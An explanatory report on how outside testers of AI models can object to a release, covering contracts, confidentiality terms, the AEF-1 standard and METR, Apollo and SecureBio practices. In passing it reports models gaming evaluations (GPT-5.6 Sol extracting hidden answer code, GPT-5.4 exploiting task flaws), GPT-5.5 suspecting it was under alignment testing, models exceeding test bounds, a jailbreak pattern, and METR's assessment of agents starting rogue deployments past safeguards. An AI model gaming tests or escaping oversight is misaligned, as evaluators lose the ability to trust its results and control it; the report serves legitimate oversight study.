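# How outside testers can object to the release of an AI model

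## Who tests AI models from outside, and where an objection can enter

Companies that develop large AI models test each new one before release, and the leading developers also let some outsiders test it. An outside tester is anyone who tests a model without being employed by its developer. Some belong to specialist organisations or government institutes, and others are individual experts or contract workers. They look for dangerous abilities, try to break the model's safeguards, or check the developer's safety claims. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) traces the practice at OpenAI back to the launch of the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022.

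Most of this testing depends on the developer's consent. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, described the consequence in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026): "you have to stay on their good side." A tester who concludes that a model's release should be cancelled or delayed normally has to persuade the same company that granted access and will decide whether to launch.

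### The four groups

Evaluation organisations assess models under their own names. METR, a nonprofit, measures how much a model can do without human help. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer, and SecureBio tests knowledge of virology. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, sorts the work its members commission into three kinds. In the first, an assessor confirms the developer's own tests by rerunning them or by checking whether the conclusions follow from the results. In the second, an assessor tests the same safety claim with different methods. In the third, an assessor supplies expertise the developer lacks, as when a biosecurity specialist designs a test for it. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers to pay all its assessors and never makes payment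 depend on the result. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* acknowledges free access and usage credits from several developers.

Government institutes do similar technical work with state backing. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a directorate of the science ministry, was set up in November 2023. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release. But it has no legal power to make a company share a model. That limit mattered in September 2026, when *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that AISI would not get to test the two companies' new models. A few weeks later, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026)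 reported that the Trump administration had dropped its request to developers to keep unreleased models from the British. AISI's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, apparently since renamed the "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence", which AISI named as a partner in October 2026. AISI does not pass or fail models. It regards an independent evaluation as a snapshot of a system's capabilities and vulnerabilities, and considers the science too young to certify that a system is safe.

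Developers also recruit individual experts. Many are external red-teamers, who try to make a model misbehave or get round its safeguards. Others only judge how useful the model would be in their own field. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave a panel of biologists and other specialists a version that refuses nothing and asked them to run scenarios they devised themselves. The panel members then scored how far the model's guidance would get a novice compared with an expert like themselves.

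Developers pay contract workers, directly or through a vendor, to probe, rate or correct a model's outputs. These workers often have a narrow view of the model. Ahmad and colleagues note that an ordinary chat window encourages testers to explore, whereas a data-labelling screen steers them towards specific tasks. Much contract work is presumably closer to the labelling screen. Someone whose job is to score replies from one to five has no obvious place to say that the model should not be released.

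### From contract to launch

An engagement starts when the developer chooses a tester and a question. Ahmad and colleagues explain that internal teams generally set the first priorities, since they have seen the early results, and that the outside experts may then narrow or widen the scope. The tester signs a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which forbids revealing what the developer calls confidential. Secrecy can also apply within the tester's organisation. Under METR's confidentiality policy, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by codename (METR, 2026). A METR researcher with doubts therefore has few colleagues to discuss them with.

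Next the developer picks the checkpoint, a saved version of the model from one stage of its training. This choice affects what evidence an objection could later use. An early checkpoint leaves time to change course, but Ahmad and colleagues warn that findings from it may be obsolete once the developer has added abilities or safeguards. The final checkpoint is the right one to test, but it comes late. Until recently, outsiders usually tested the final checkpoint and often got it shortly before the public did, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026).

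Outside testers have the most freedom during the testing itself, at least when the developer has asked for an open-ended assessment. For example, when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model of June 2026, OpenAI supplied the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version and the model's raw chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering. METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task (measured by how long a skilled person needs) at which the model succeeds half the time. But the model cheated on the tests more often than any public model METR had run on the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) got a horizon of about 11.3 hours by counting the cheating as failure and more than 270 hours by counting it as success. Leaving those attempts out gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from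 13 to 11,400 hours. METR made its own judgement that none of these figures was a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not far beyond its rivals, based on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI provided.

The tester then sends preliminary findings to the developer. An objection could enter most naturally at this point, because the model has not launched and someone at the company is reading. For GPT-5, Sato, commenting on METR's behalf, mentioned an interim report sent to OpenAI on August 1, 2025. METR published its report on August 7, the day the model launched. Individual red-teamers usually submit more granular findings. OpenAI asks them to log the prompt and the model's output, the type of problem, a risk level and their reasons for choosing it. Company staff then decide whether each example breaks an existing policy and, if no policy covers it, whether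 to write one. Ahmad and colleagues accept that red-teamers and the company may disagree about what is safe or acceptable. When they do, the company decides what happens to the model.

Most contracts let the developer review a tester's text before publication, and often approve it. OpenAI could legally have stopped METR from sharing any conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol's risks that depended on non-public information, although METR reports that the review changed none of its conclusions. Four developers had no right of approval over METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, but each could withdraw from the exercise partway through without anyone announcing it.

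The developer also writes the system card, the document that accompanies a model and describes its tests and risks. Outside testers' results typically appear there as a summary, and the developer decides its length. For example, METR's evaluation of GPT-5 is in section 5.1.3.7 of that model's system card.

The company then decides whether to launch the model. The Frontier Model Forum says that outside assessments complement a developer's internal safety processes and corporate governance but do not replace them; the developer judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The same applies to embedded evaluators, outsiders to whom some companies have begun to give nearly as much access as staff. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states, "The safety of our models remains our responsibility".

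### Flaws, assessments and objections

Outside testers give developers three sorts of message, which people easily confuse. One is a flaw report, which describes something the model does. Red-teamers working on DALL-E 2 found that some visual synonyms, harmless-sounding descriptions of things that look like forbidden ones, got sexual images past the filters. OpenAI strengthened the filters and then released the system. Because the company had a fix, nobody needed to discuss whether to launch.

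A risk assessment is a judgement about how dangerous a model or a practice is. It can be unwelcome to the developer without recommending any action. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed their early warning threshold. A reader might be reassured by the first finding or see the second as a reason to slow down, and METR's judgement is consistent with either response.

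An objection is a claim that a release should be delayed, changed or cancelled. It depends on a judgment about how much risk is tolerable, which no test result can supply. A tester can therefore report an alarming ability and still support the launch because the safeguards look adequate. A tester who has found nothing wrong could also object that three days were too few to find anything. The procedures described above have established places to record flaws and assessments, such as a log entry or a paragraph in the system card. A tester can submit an objection the same way, but the developer may then treat it as one more finding to weigh.

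### What an objection route would need

An objection route is a defined way to tell a developer that it should delay, change or stop a release. To count as one, an arrangement needs four features:

- **A named recipient.** The tester has to know who receives the objection, and that person should be able to affect the launch or reach those who can.
- **A duty to respond.** The recipient must answer, with reasons, though not necessarily agree. A route is weaker than a veto.
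- **A deadline before launch.** Both the objection and the answer have to come while the company can still act on them.
- **Protection for the objector.** Otherwise testers with something to lose will keep quiet, and a lack of objections will tell the company very little.

Evaluators and critics of the companies both care about the duty to respond. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cautions that even evaluators with deep access may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions. The newsletter of Torchbearer Community, a group critical of the present system, summarises a blunter argument by its co-founder Gabriel Alfour, that a perfectly trustworthy warning matters only if someone is required to act on it. This goes further than a duty to respond, because a company could reply to every objection and still launch on schedule.

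Existing practice contains parts of a route for objections. When OpenAI prepared gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, it asked outside assessors to review its method for estimating the worst that a malicious user could do with it. The assessors sent structured recommendations over several weeks. OpenAI changed parts of the method, recorded which recommendations it had adopted, and gave reasons for rejecting the others. It may have been obliged to respond, but the recommendations concerned how to measure the risk, not whether to release the model. METR delivered its interim report on GPT-5 before launch. The contract excerpts OpenAI has published cover confidentiality and publication, and contain no obligation to answer an objection.

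### What a dissatisfied tester can do

Without a route for objections, a tester who wants to stop or delay a release has to improvise. The mildest option is to tell the person at the company who arranged the access. This breaches no contract and may well get a flaw fixed. But that person may have no say over the launch, and nobody else outside the company will know about the warning. Even this uses up some goodwill. METR has acknowledged that its need for strong working relationships with companies affected its judgement calls, including how readily it pushed back when they wanted passages removed.

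A tester can bypass their contact at the company and take an objection to executives or the board, who can postpone a launch. This causes friction with the staff who decide whom to invite next time. It is also much easier for the head of an evaluation organisation than for a contract worker who deals only with a vendor and may not know whom to write to.

A tester can refuse to give an assessment. If the tester's name lends credibility to a system card, refusing penalises the developer and keeps that name off a conclusion the tester does not hold. But the developer can launch anyway, and the tester has given up its chance to put evidence on the record. The public also cannot distinguish a refusal from an engagement that never took place, unless the tester is allowed to explain itself. Under the arrangement described in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), OpenAI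 gives Apollo a similar permission, to publicly describe the conditions and limits of its work.

Publishing is the most visible way for a tester to object. Before launch, nearly everything worth publishing is confidential, so a tester who publishes without approval risks a breach of contract claim and the loss of future access. After launch, a tester can often repeat the experiment on the public version and publish freely, but by then the developer has already released the model.

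The remaining option is to go to a government or legislature, which may have powers that testers lack, but an NDA may prevent this. The NDA excerpts that OpenAI has published allow disclosures required by law or a court order, and it is not clear that a tester's voluntary warning qualifies. The tester faces that legal uncertainty, and perhaps a lawyer's fees, without knowing whether the official can do anything before the launch date.

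There are five competing views on what should replace these improvised arrangements. Developers tend to treat outside testing as confidential advice, while evaluation organisations want the freedom to refuse, to publish and to state the limits of their work. Others would place evaluators inside the company, give testers a legal right to report to government, or rely on testers whom the developer can neither choose nor dismiss. The disagreement is largely about four questions: whether testers get enough time to support an objection, whether confidentiality keeps adverse findings from the public, whether objections have ever changed a release, and what an individual red-teamer or contract worker can do alone.

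## The developers' case: outside testing as confidential advice

Developers argue that a tester who thinks a model is unfit for release should tell the company in confidence and let it decide. OpenAI expressed this view in its entry for the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a scheme under which AI companies report how they manage risk. OpenAI described its model review process as "informed by" the results of outside tests.

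### Who answers for the launch

If a released model hurts people, the company has to answer to them, and perhaps to courts and regulators, but an outside tester normally does not. A tester with the power to cancel a launch could block a safe model or allow the release of a dangerous one with few consequences for itself, while the company would bear the consequences of either mistake.

The tester also sees only part of the evidence. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes how its member companies typically reach a decision. An internal team first measures whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, such as the ability to substantially help someone make a biological weapon. If it has, the company adds safeguards, tests them, and considers how people will use the model. An outside tester might contribute to one of these steps and know little about the others.

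The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that each kind of outside work can establish only a little. Someone who reviews the design of a test cannot catch errors in how the company ran it. Someone who reviews the written safety argument sees the system as its designers intended it and may miss how it behaves under stress. The results of attempts to break safeguards depend heavily on the tester's skill. The field also lacks technical standards, so two assessors may design their studies too differently for anyone to compare the results. If only one of them objects to a release, somebody has to weigh their views, and developers think the people with the most evidence should do it.

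This is a good argument against giving any single tester a veto, but a much weaker one against requiring a company to reply to objections, because a company with all the evidence should be able to explain why an objection is mistaken.

### Secrets, hazards and mistakes

Developers say that confidentiality lets them show testers more. When AISI tested GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave it prototype safeguards, the design of the monitoring system, the company's policy on biological content and the monitoring models' chains of thought. OpenAI described this access in a survey for *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades AI companies on safety. The material helped AISI find weaknesses faster. It would help an attacker in the same way, so a company would presumably not share it if it expected it to be published.

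Some findings are dangerous to publish. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that AISI's experts found a single attack pattern that got GPT-5.5 to produce harmful cybersecurity content across the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied. They then built a tool that reapplied the pattern at every turn of a conversation. Publishing the tool before OpenAI had a fix would have helped anyone who wanted to misuse the model. OpenAI also told the Future of Life Institute that the British and American government institutes themselves want some of their findings kept internal. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers, as summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), calls for outside evaluators to follow strict confidentiality protocols.

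Another argument is that test results can be inaccurate. When METR tested GPT-5.4, its first estimate of the model's time horizon was roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers found that some of the model's successes came from exploiting flaws in the tasks, and excluding those lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. Results can also be too low. In one set of AISI's cybersecurity tests, raising the amount of text the model could process from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units in which models read and write) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the limit. OpenAI uses both examples to argue that a score means little without an account of how the tester got it. The examples show why someone should check a result before publication, but not that the developer must approve it. The correction to the GPT-5.4 figure seems to have come from METR's own evaluation.

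The last argument is that a company can fix a weakness more safely if attackers do not learn of it first. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* credits the British and American institutes with concrete improvements to the company's systems, including through their work on safeguards against biological misuse. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the principles for outside assessment OpenAI published on September 22, 2026 would give developers time to fix problems before findings are published and let them ask for redactions.

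Under those principles, OpenAI also wants assessors to examine its safety cases, which are structured arguments that the company is managing the risks of some activity adequately. Each safety case consists of specific claims that evidence can test. Several assessors would each take a part, according to their expertise. They would check whether the evidence is sound, whether staff kept to the conditions in the safety case, and whether the training methods reward deception. They would also test the safeguards, and OpenAI says it wants them to "reach their own conclusions about the effectiveness of our safeguards". This could help a tester who wants to object, because it is easier to argue that a company has broken one of its own conditions than that a risk is too high in general.

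Software security researchers commonly give a vendor a few months to fix a flaw before they publish it. The researcher usually sets the date and publishes then, whether or not the vendor has finished. But a tester of an unreleased AI model who needs written approval to publish can't enforce such a deadline. The notice period also delays only the publication of the flaw, so the company can still launch the model during that period.

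### What testers sign

In November 2025, OpenAI published three passages it called "illustrative" from its contracts with pre-release assessors. Two use the term "Supplier" for the tester and the third uses "Researcher" and "Receiving Party", so they probably come from more than one agreement.

Testers may use their results for research, academic publication, science or education, provided the use is not commercial. On a plain reading, an evaluation company could not resell its findings to an insurer. In some contracts the tester keeps the right to use the results, while in others OpenAI "licenses back" that right, which implies that OpenAI owns the work.

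Even for non-commercial research, the tester has to submit the text and get OpenAI's written approval before any publication or disclosure. OpenAI says it reviews for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the published wording does not limit OpenAI to those grounds or set a deadline for its answer.

The outputs of unreleased models are confidential, along with anything the tester creates or discovers by using them. An unreleased model is any version or snapshot that is not public on the date when the tester proposes to publish. Once the final version is public, the tester's results from it are no longer confidential under this rule, but results from an earlier checkpoint, or from a version without safeguards that OpenAI never releases, still are.

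A separate passage defines confidential information much more broadly, to include OpenAI's business, finances, customers and technology, all of the tester's work product, and the terms of the contract itself. A tester therefore needs permission even to show people what it has agreed not to say. The usual exceptions apply to information that is already public, that the tester already had, or that came from someone entitled to share it.

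The tester's duty of confidentiality ends two years after OpenAI discloses the information, except for trade secrets, which the tester must protect for as long as they remain trade secrets. The excerpts do not define "trade secret". A developer could plausibly argue that the term covers details of how a model was trained or how its monitors work, and a tester who disagreed would want legal advice. Even for information that isn't a trade secret, the model would probably have been replaced before the two years ended.

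There are two other exceptions besides the two-year limit. A researcher may publish non-commercial work without approval if the results come from the publicly available version. A tester may also disclose what a law or court order requires, but must then make diligent efforts to limit what it discloses, seek confidential treatment or a protective order, and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings. Some whistleblower statutes also override an NDA.

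None of these passages gives a tester a way to object to a release, but they are excerpts, and the full contracts may contain terms that OpenAI did not publish.

### A serious flaw two days before launch

Suppose OpenAI plans to launch a model on Thursday. On Tuesday, a tester working with the final checkpoint gets around the safeguards and obtains detailed help with a biological weapon. Assume that all the published passages apply to this tester.

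On Tuesday the tester can tell OpenAI everything, including that the launch should wait, because the excerpts put no limit on what a tester may say to the company. The sensible course is for the tester to send the prompts and outputs to the person who arranged the access, say plainly that they recommend a delay, and ask that person to pass the recommendation to whoever approves the launch. OpenAI may then fix the flaw, postpone the launch or go ahead, and the published terms don't require it to reply.

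The tester cannot show the flaw to a journalist, or to another evaluation organisation for a second opinion. Even saying "we advised OpenAI to wait" would probably need approval, because the advice rests on confidential work and the statement would reveal an unannounced launch. Before going to a government official, the tester would need to find a statute that protects voluntary reports. Even with a court order, involving OpenAI in the proceedings could easily take up the two days.

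The tester has more freedom once the model becomes public on Thursday. OpenAI has told the Future of Life Institute that testers need no approval to publish evaluations they run independently on a released model. The tester can therefore try the attack again with an ordinary account, though it will fail if OpenAI has fixed the flaw. If it still works, the tester can probably publish the result, but the excerpts don't make clear whether a test is "independent" if the tester learned the attack under an NDA. A tester whose result includes instructions for a weapon would have other reasons to hesitate.

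In either case, the tester needs written approval to reveal that it warned the company on Tuesday. This restriction would last at least two years.

A developer could fairly say that the system has worked well here. The warning went immediately to the only people who could fix the model, and no attacker learned of it. This is right if the company acts on the warning. Otherwise, users are exposed from Thursday onwards and have no way of learning that the company knew.

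### Terms at other companies

OpenAI has been more open about its contracts than most of its rivals. In July 2025, four months before it published the excerpts, it described much the same arrangement in the Future of Life Institute's *Survey Responses* (2025). The best comparison with the other companies also comes from the institute's surveys, which record short answers to set questions. xAI's entry dates from November 2025 and the others from July 2026.

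| Developer | Who writes the account published with the model | Can the tester publish separately? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI summarises, or agrees excerpts with the tester, and has the final say | With approval for pre-release results; freely for independent tests of the released model |
| Anthropic | Anthropic summarises the key findings | Yes, after company review and possible redaction |
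| Google DeepMind | Google DeepMind writes high-level summaries and has the final say | No such arrangement reported |
| Meta | No answer given | No answer given |
| xAI | No answer given | Yes, after company review and possible redaction |

Google DeepMind's arrangement gives testers the least control over how their work appears. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, outside testers chose their own methods and handed over their analyses and raw data. The company's experts rated the severity of each harm and wrote the reports, according to the Future of Life Institute. A tester who thought a finding was serious enough to stop the launch would have had to rely on those experts to rate it that way. Meta named its outside testers in the 2026 survey, including Apollo Research and the security firm Irregular, but the survey shows no answer from Meta on publication.

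The Chinese developer Z.ai gave the most liberal answer, saying in 2025 that evaluators could publish without its approval once a model was released. But in the 2026 survey it reported commissioning no outside tests of dangerous capabilities, so evaluators may rarely have used that freedom.

Confidentiality also protects testers from developers. Google DeepMind says it does not log outside testers' prompts or the model's replies, and OpenAI offers the same on request where technically feasible. This stops a company from learning an evaluator's private test questions and, deliberately or not, training its next model on them.

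### Tests that went out of bounds

In the summer of 2026 developers gained another reason to want tighter terms. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two of its partners, AISI and Irregular, had reported cybersecurity tests in which models went beyond the testers' intended bounds. The tests used unusual configurations, some with lowered safeguards, to measure what the models could do. Other developers' models caused some of the events. OpenAI said it would review how it agrees the scope of a test, how testers isolate and monitor the model, when they must stop, and how they report incidents.

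Most of that is hard to dispute. A careless test can harm people who never agreed to take part, and an evaluator who runs one should expect questions about its methods. But rules about running a test safely are separate from rules about what the tester may say afterwards. Both partners told OpenAI what had happened, and AISI published its own account. The incidents could still make objecting harder indirectly, because models with lowered safeguards often provide the strongest evidence of danger, and developers may become slower to share them. OpenAI says it wants to preserve rigorous independent testing while it makes the changes.

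### Who keeps the record of dissent

The main objection to the developers' case is that the developer benefits from a launch and also controls the record of who advised against it. Dissent can be left out of that record without anyone being dishonest, because a product team under pressure may sincerely believe that an objection is inaccurate or is a detail that doesn't belong in a summary.

Expert reviewers for the Future of Life Institute made a related complaint in 2026, finding that almost no company gets genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations. They cited payment by developers and how little companies disclose about testers' freedom to publish. In its answer to the survey, OpenAI listed only METR and the British and American institutes as having no financial ties to it.

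A summary can also mislead even if everything in it is true. Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly after learning that high scores might block its deployment. It answered practically every question correctly. But in 52% of the samples from this test, its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected its alignment was being tested, while none of the comparison samples did. Someone who wanted to reassure the public could report the scores and leave out the suspicion.

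OpenAI published both halves of that result, and developers can cite this as evidence that they do not just suppress awkward findings. They can also point out that OpenAI shows testers its summaries before release so that they can correct factual errors, and that Google DeepMind checks testers' independence before hiring them and says their pay never depends on their conclusions. Developers can argue, too, that hiding a serious flaw would put a company's reputation at considerable risk, because any outsider can test a model after launch. Some terms are also becoming less restrictive. The November 2026 agreement for embedded evaluators at OpenAI, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), bars the company from asking Apollo Research for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes a protocol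 for resolving disputes.

A tester whose contact ignores a warning may be able to use the developer's whistleblowing policy. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its policy protects contractors, research collaborators and suppliers with access to its systems. They can raise safety concerns even when no particular rule has been broken, and they can take them to the board. This is closer to a way to object to a release than anything in the contract excerpts. However, the policy is designed for investigations and is probably too slow for a launch. The tester in the example had two days, and the only timetable that any company reported in the survey allowed seven days to acknowledge a concern and thirty to give an update.

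These replies are more convincing for findings than for objections. If a company leaves a flaw out of its system card, other people can rediscover it in the public model, but they can't learn from the model that a tester recommended delaying the launch. Only the company and the tester know about that recommendation, and the tester needs the company's permission to mention it. Yet a sentence such as "we advised against release on this date" need not contain a trade secret or help an attacker, so the developers' best reasons for confidentiality hardly apply to it after launch. Developers might answer that nobody can check a bare statement of dissent, and that it could do great damage even if it rested on one tester's misreading. That worry is reasonable before launch, when nobody else can examine the model, but weaker afterwards, when the company can publish its reply and other testers can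 examine the model themselves.

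## The evaluators' case: freedom to refuse, to publish and to state limits

Evaluation organisations generally accept that the developer decides whether to launch. They want control over how their name is used and what is published under it. They think an outsider's real influence comes from its published judgement. It can decline to assess a model, say what it was unable to see, and explain how the developer's conditions weakened its conclusion.

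Suppose a developer gives an organisation four days with a new model, but no version with the safeguards removed, and the organisation finds nothing alarming. If it publishes only that, its reputation will reassure people more than its work justifies. It could add that it had no time for the harder attacks, so that readers know the result is weak evidence of safety. It could also refuse to give any assessment, as Apollo Research did with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and so withhold its endorsement.

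A caveat only works if a customer, a journalist or a legislator notices it and holds it against the company. METR has been modest about its own role. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that the organisation never meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. A refusal is even easier to miss. If a METR team walked away from an unreleased model, the secrecy rules in METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) could keep most of the team's colleagues from hearing of it.

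### What AEF-1 requires

In late 2025 a group of evaluators turned these ideas into a common standard, AEF-1, subtitled "Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations". Version 1 is dated December 4, 2025. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organisations, held its public launch in San Diego. Transluce's invitation, *AI Evaluator Forum*, advertised a new standard for independent evaluations and listed speakers from METR, SecureBio, the RAND Corporation and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab. It also listed Conrad Stosz, a former acting director of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the first-named author of AEF-1.

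Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) explain in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* that under AEF-1 an evaluator must at least be able to put open-ended queries to the model, and should ideally be able to examine its internal workings. An evaluator confined to a fixed list of questions can't follow up a strange answer. Under the standard, an evaluator also needs enough computing power to repeat and vary its tests, and enough time to be thorough. Neither Adan and colleagues nor SecureBio, which has published an account of how it meets the standard, mentions a minimum number of days, so the evaluator apparently has to judge for itself how much time is enough.

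SecureBio asks for a version of the model as close as possible to the one the public will get, with the same tools and safeguards. It also asks for a version without safety filters or safety training, which shows what the model could do for someone who got past the protections. It then publishes which versions it received. If its access was too limited to assess something important, it says so in its public report.

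The independence requirements cover money and judgement. SecureBio lets some companies pay the cost of an assessment and takes no payment from others, and it discloses in each public report whether the company paid. It never accepts funding that depends on the results. It also chooses its own methods and controls the analysis, interpretation and write-up. Under AEF-1 that autonomy extends to the scope of the evaluation. This matters for objections because a developer that sets the scope can stop a tester from examining the question most likely to delay a launch.

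The transparency requirements are meant to let readers judge the result. SecureBio discloses which tests it ran, with what tools and settings, how the model scored and how long it had access. If its access was inadequate, it also explains how that probably affected its judgement of the risk. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), similarly asks evaluators to state explicitly which risks they are testing for and in which settings their results apply.

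AEF-1 also limits secrecy, at least as SecureBio applies it. An evaluator may withhold protected intellectual property or material that would help someone cause harm. A developer has no authority to remove a result for being unfavourable. If the evaluator leaves something out, it must say whether the omission materially affects its conclusions.

AEF-1 governs how an evaluator works and reports. Neither account of it mentions any provision for recommending against a release, a person to receive such a recommendation or a duty to answer it. AEF-1 could still strengthen an objection. A tester who complains that four days were too few would have a stronger case if they could show that the developer's conditions fell below a published minimum, rather than only giving an opinion.

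Adan and colleagues make the more basic complaint that AEF-1 assumes an evaluator already has enough access to be worth assessing, and that well-resourced organisations wrote most of it. Their study covers twelve African evaluation projects and three joint testing exercises by government institutes. In one of those exercises, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and annotated test data in Kiswahili, but there is no record of it running a model itself or having any right to rerun the tests later. Across the African projects, evaluators who controlled the design of a test but not the infrastructure it ran on achieved partial independence at most.

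The researchers have not yet applied their framework to third-party evaluators in high-income countries, but SecureBio and METR seem to have much the same problem. They can design whatever test they like, but only the developer can supply the model they need, and it can stop supplying it.

### SecureBio's right to decline

SecureBio adds some practices of its own to AEF-1. The one most like an objection is a right to modify or decline an evaluation, but only when protections against harmful use of its testing are inadequate. Its tests probe dangerous biological knowledge, so presumably someone could use the test material, or the answers it draws out, to do harm. If SecureBio gets poor access, it says it will note this in its report. It doesn't list opposition to a launch as a reason to refuse anything.

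SecureBio's other additions make its judgement harder to game. It keeps some tasks private and regularly compares a model's scores on those with its scores on the shared ones. A model that does much better on the shared tasks may have seen them in training. SecureBio also plants canary strings, unique snippets of text that reveal whether a test has leaked. Developers receive only overall statistics, so they can't tell which tasks the model failed and train it on those. Without these precautions, a developer could improve the score of a model that is no safer, and a clean result would be weak evidence of safety.

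Where disclosure is appropriate, SecureBio publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's, so that nobody takes its findings out of context. It did this for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Developers see the report in advance and can identify confidential business information for removal. SecureBio also publishes corrections when it finds an error or changes its opinion, which gives it an accepted way to say after a launch that its earlier assessment was too reassuring.

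SecureBio has set these rules for itself, and they bind a developer only as far as the contract repeats them. The contract terms OpenAI has published require its written approval for anything based on an unreleased model. A promise that a company may not redact unfavourable findings is stronger when the company has signed it too, as OpenAI has with Apollo Research. Even then, the promise protects only a report about the model. If SecureBio published a finding that a model gives dangerous help with virology, the company would still not have to explain why it launched the model.

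### METR's terms, old and new

METR set out its current principles in October 2026 as its "approach to working with AI companies". Three reviews of Anthropic that METR published within about two weeks show what changed.

The earliest review, from October 20, was still written under the old terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could remove any part of their text or veto all of it. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers made small edits after its comments but changed none of their conclusions. They based the review only on Anthropic's internal risk report, and they expected different terms in future. A company with a veto can look generous in every published review, because the public never sees the ones it blocked.

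For the two reviews of November 5, Anthropic could still redact any non-public information. But METR now had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so, and to say whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. METR used that right in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't make all its safety information public, so it shows evaluators more and has them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions.

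METR therefore gave up control over which evidence was published but kept the right to warn readers that some was missing. This too is a right to report. If METR concluded that Anthropic should not release a model, it could presumably publish that as one of its conclusions about risk. But the redaction terms don't require Anthropic to respond or to let METR speak before the launch.

### The pilot of February to March 2026

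METR worked out many of these ideas in a larger exercise earlier in the year. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) had proposed regular assessments of whether the whole frontier AI industry posed a significant near-term risk of losing control of its systems. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot, which covered February 16 to March 16, 2026.

METR wanted to know whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chain of thought. Each also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI internally, and how fast progress was. METR combined this with published research and its own tests of public and internal models.

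METR then wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote a single public report that left out the rest. It organised the evidence into means (what harmful actions agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether the attempts could get past the safeguards). METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. It expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

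The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR considered this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, which had required it to submit some reports for approval. The companies received a draft one week before the planned publication date, and METR made minor edits that week to correct errors or add information the companies offered.

A company could also withdraw for any reason, without any announcement, until it approved the first piece of its non-public information for the report. METR called this the option to "exit silently". By METR's account, the approvals came after the private reports, so a company could apparently have read METR's assessment of it and then left without the public ever knowing it had taken part.

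Companies could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. It qualified that statement, or added a note in the text, only when it considered a redaction highly relevant to the risk, which it admitted was a subjective judgement. Companies removed several interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and METR added no such note about them.

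METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies shaped the pilot's design, including the silent exit, and led it to set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its core assessment, and it tried not to invite conspicuous comparisons between the companies. METR still stands by its conclusions, and wrote that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

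METR also did not design the pilot for objecting to a release. The pilot assessed companies and their internal use of AI, on a schedule unconnected to any launch. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) called periodic assessment of a whole company much more promising, for risks from misaligned models, than assessing one model at the point of public deployment. This preference makes sense, because an agent inside a company can do harm months before any customer sees it. But an evaluator who works this way has fewer occasions to say that a particular model should wait.

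### Whether disclosing the pressure is enough

The case for disclosure is that it lets readers discount the result. Someone who knows that METR rarely contested redactions can treat the report as a somewhat favourable account of the companies. Other evaluators can see which terms to refuse next time. METR also called for clearer standards on what companies should disclose to the assessor and to the public. Gyges (2026) answers the title question of *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* with a flat no, but still praises METR's candour.

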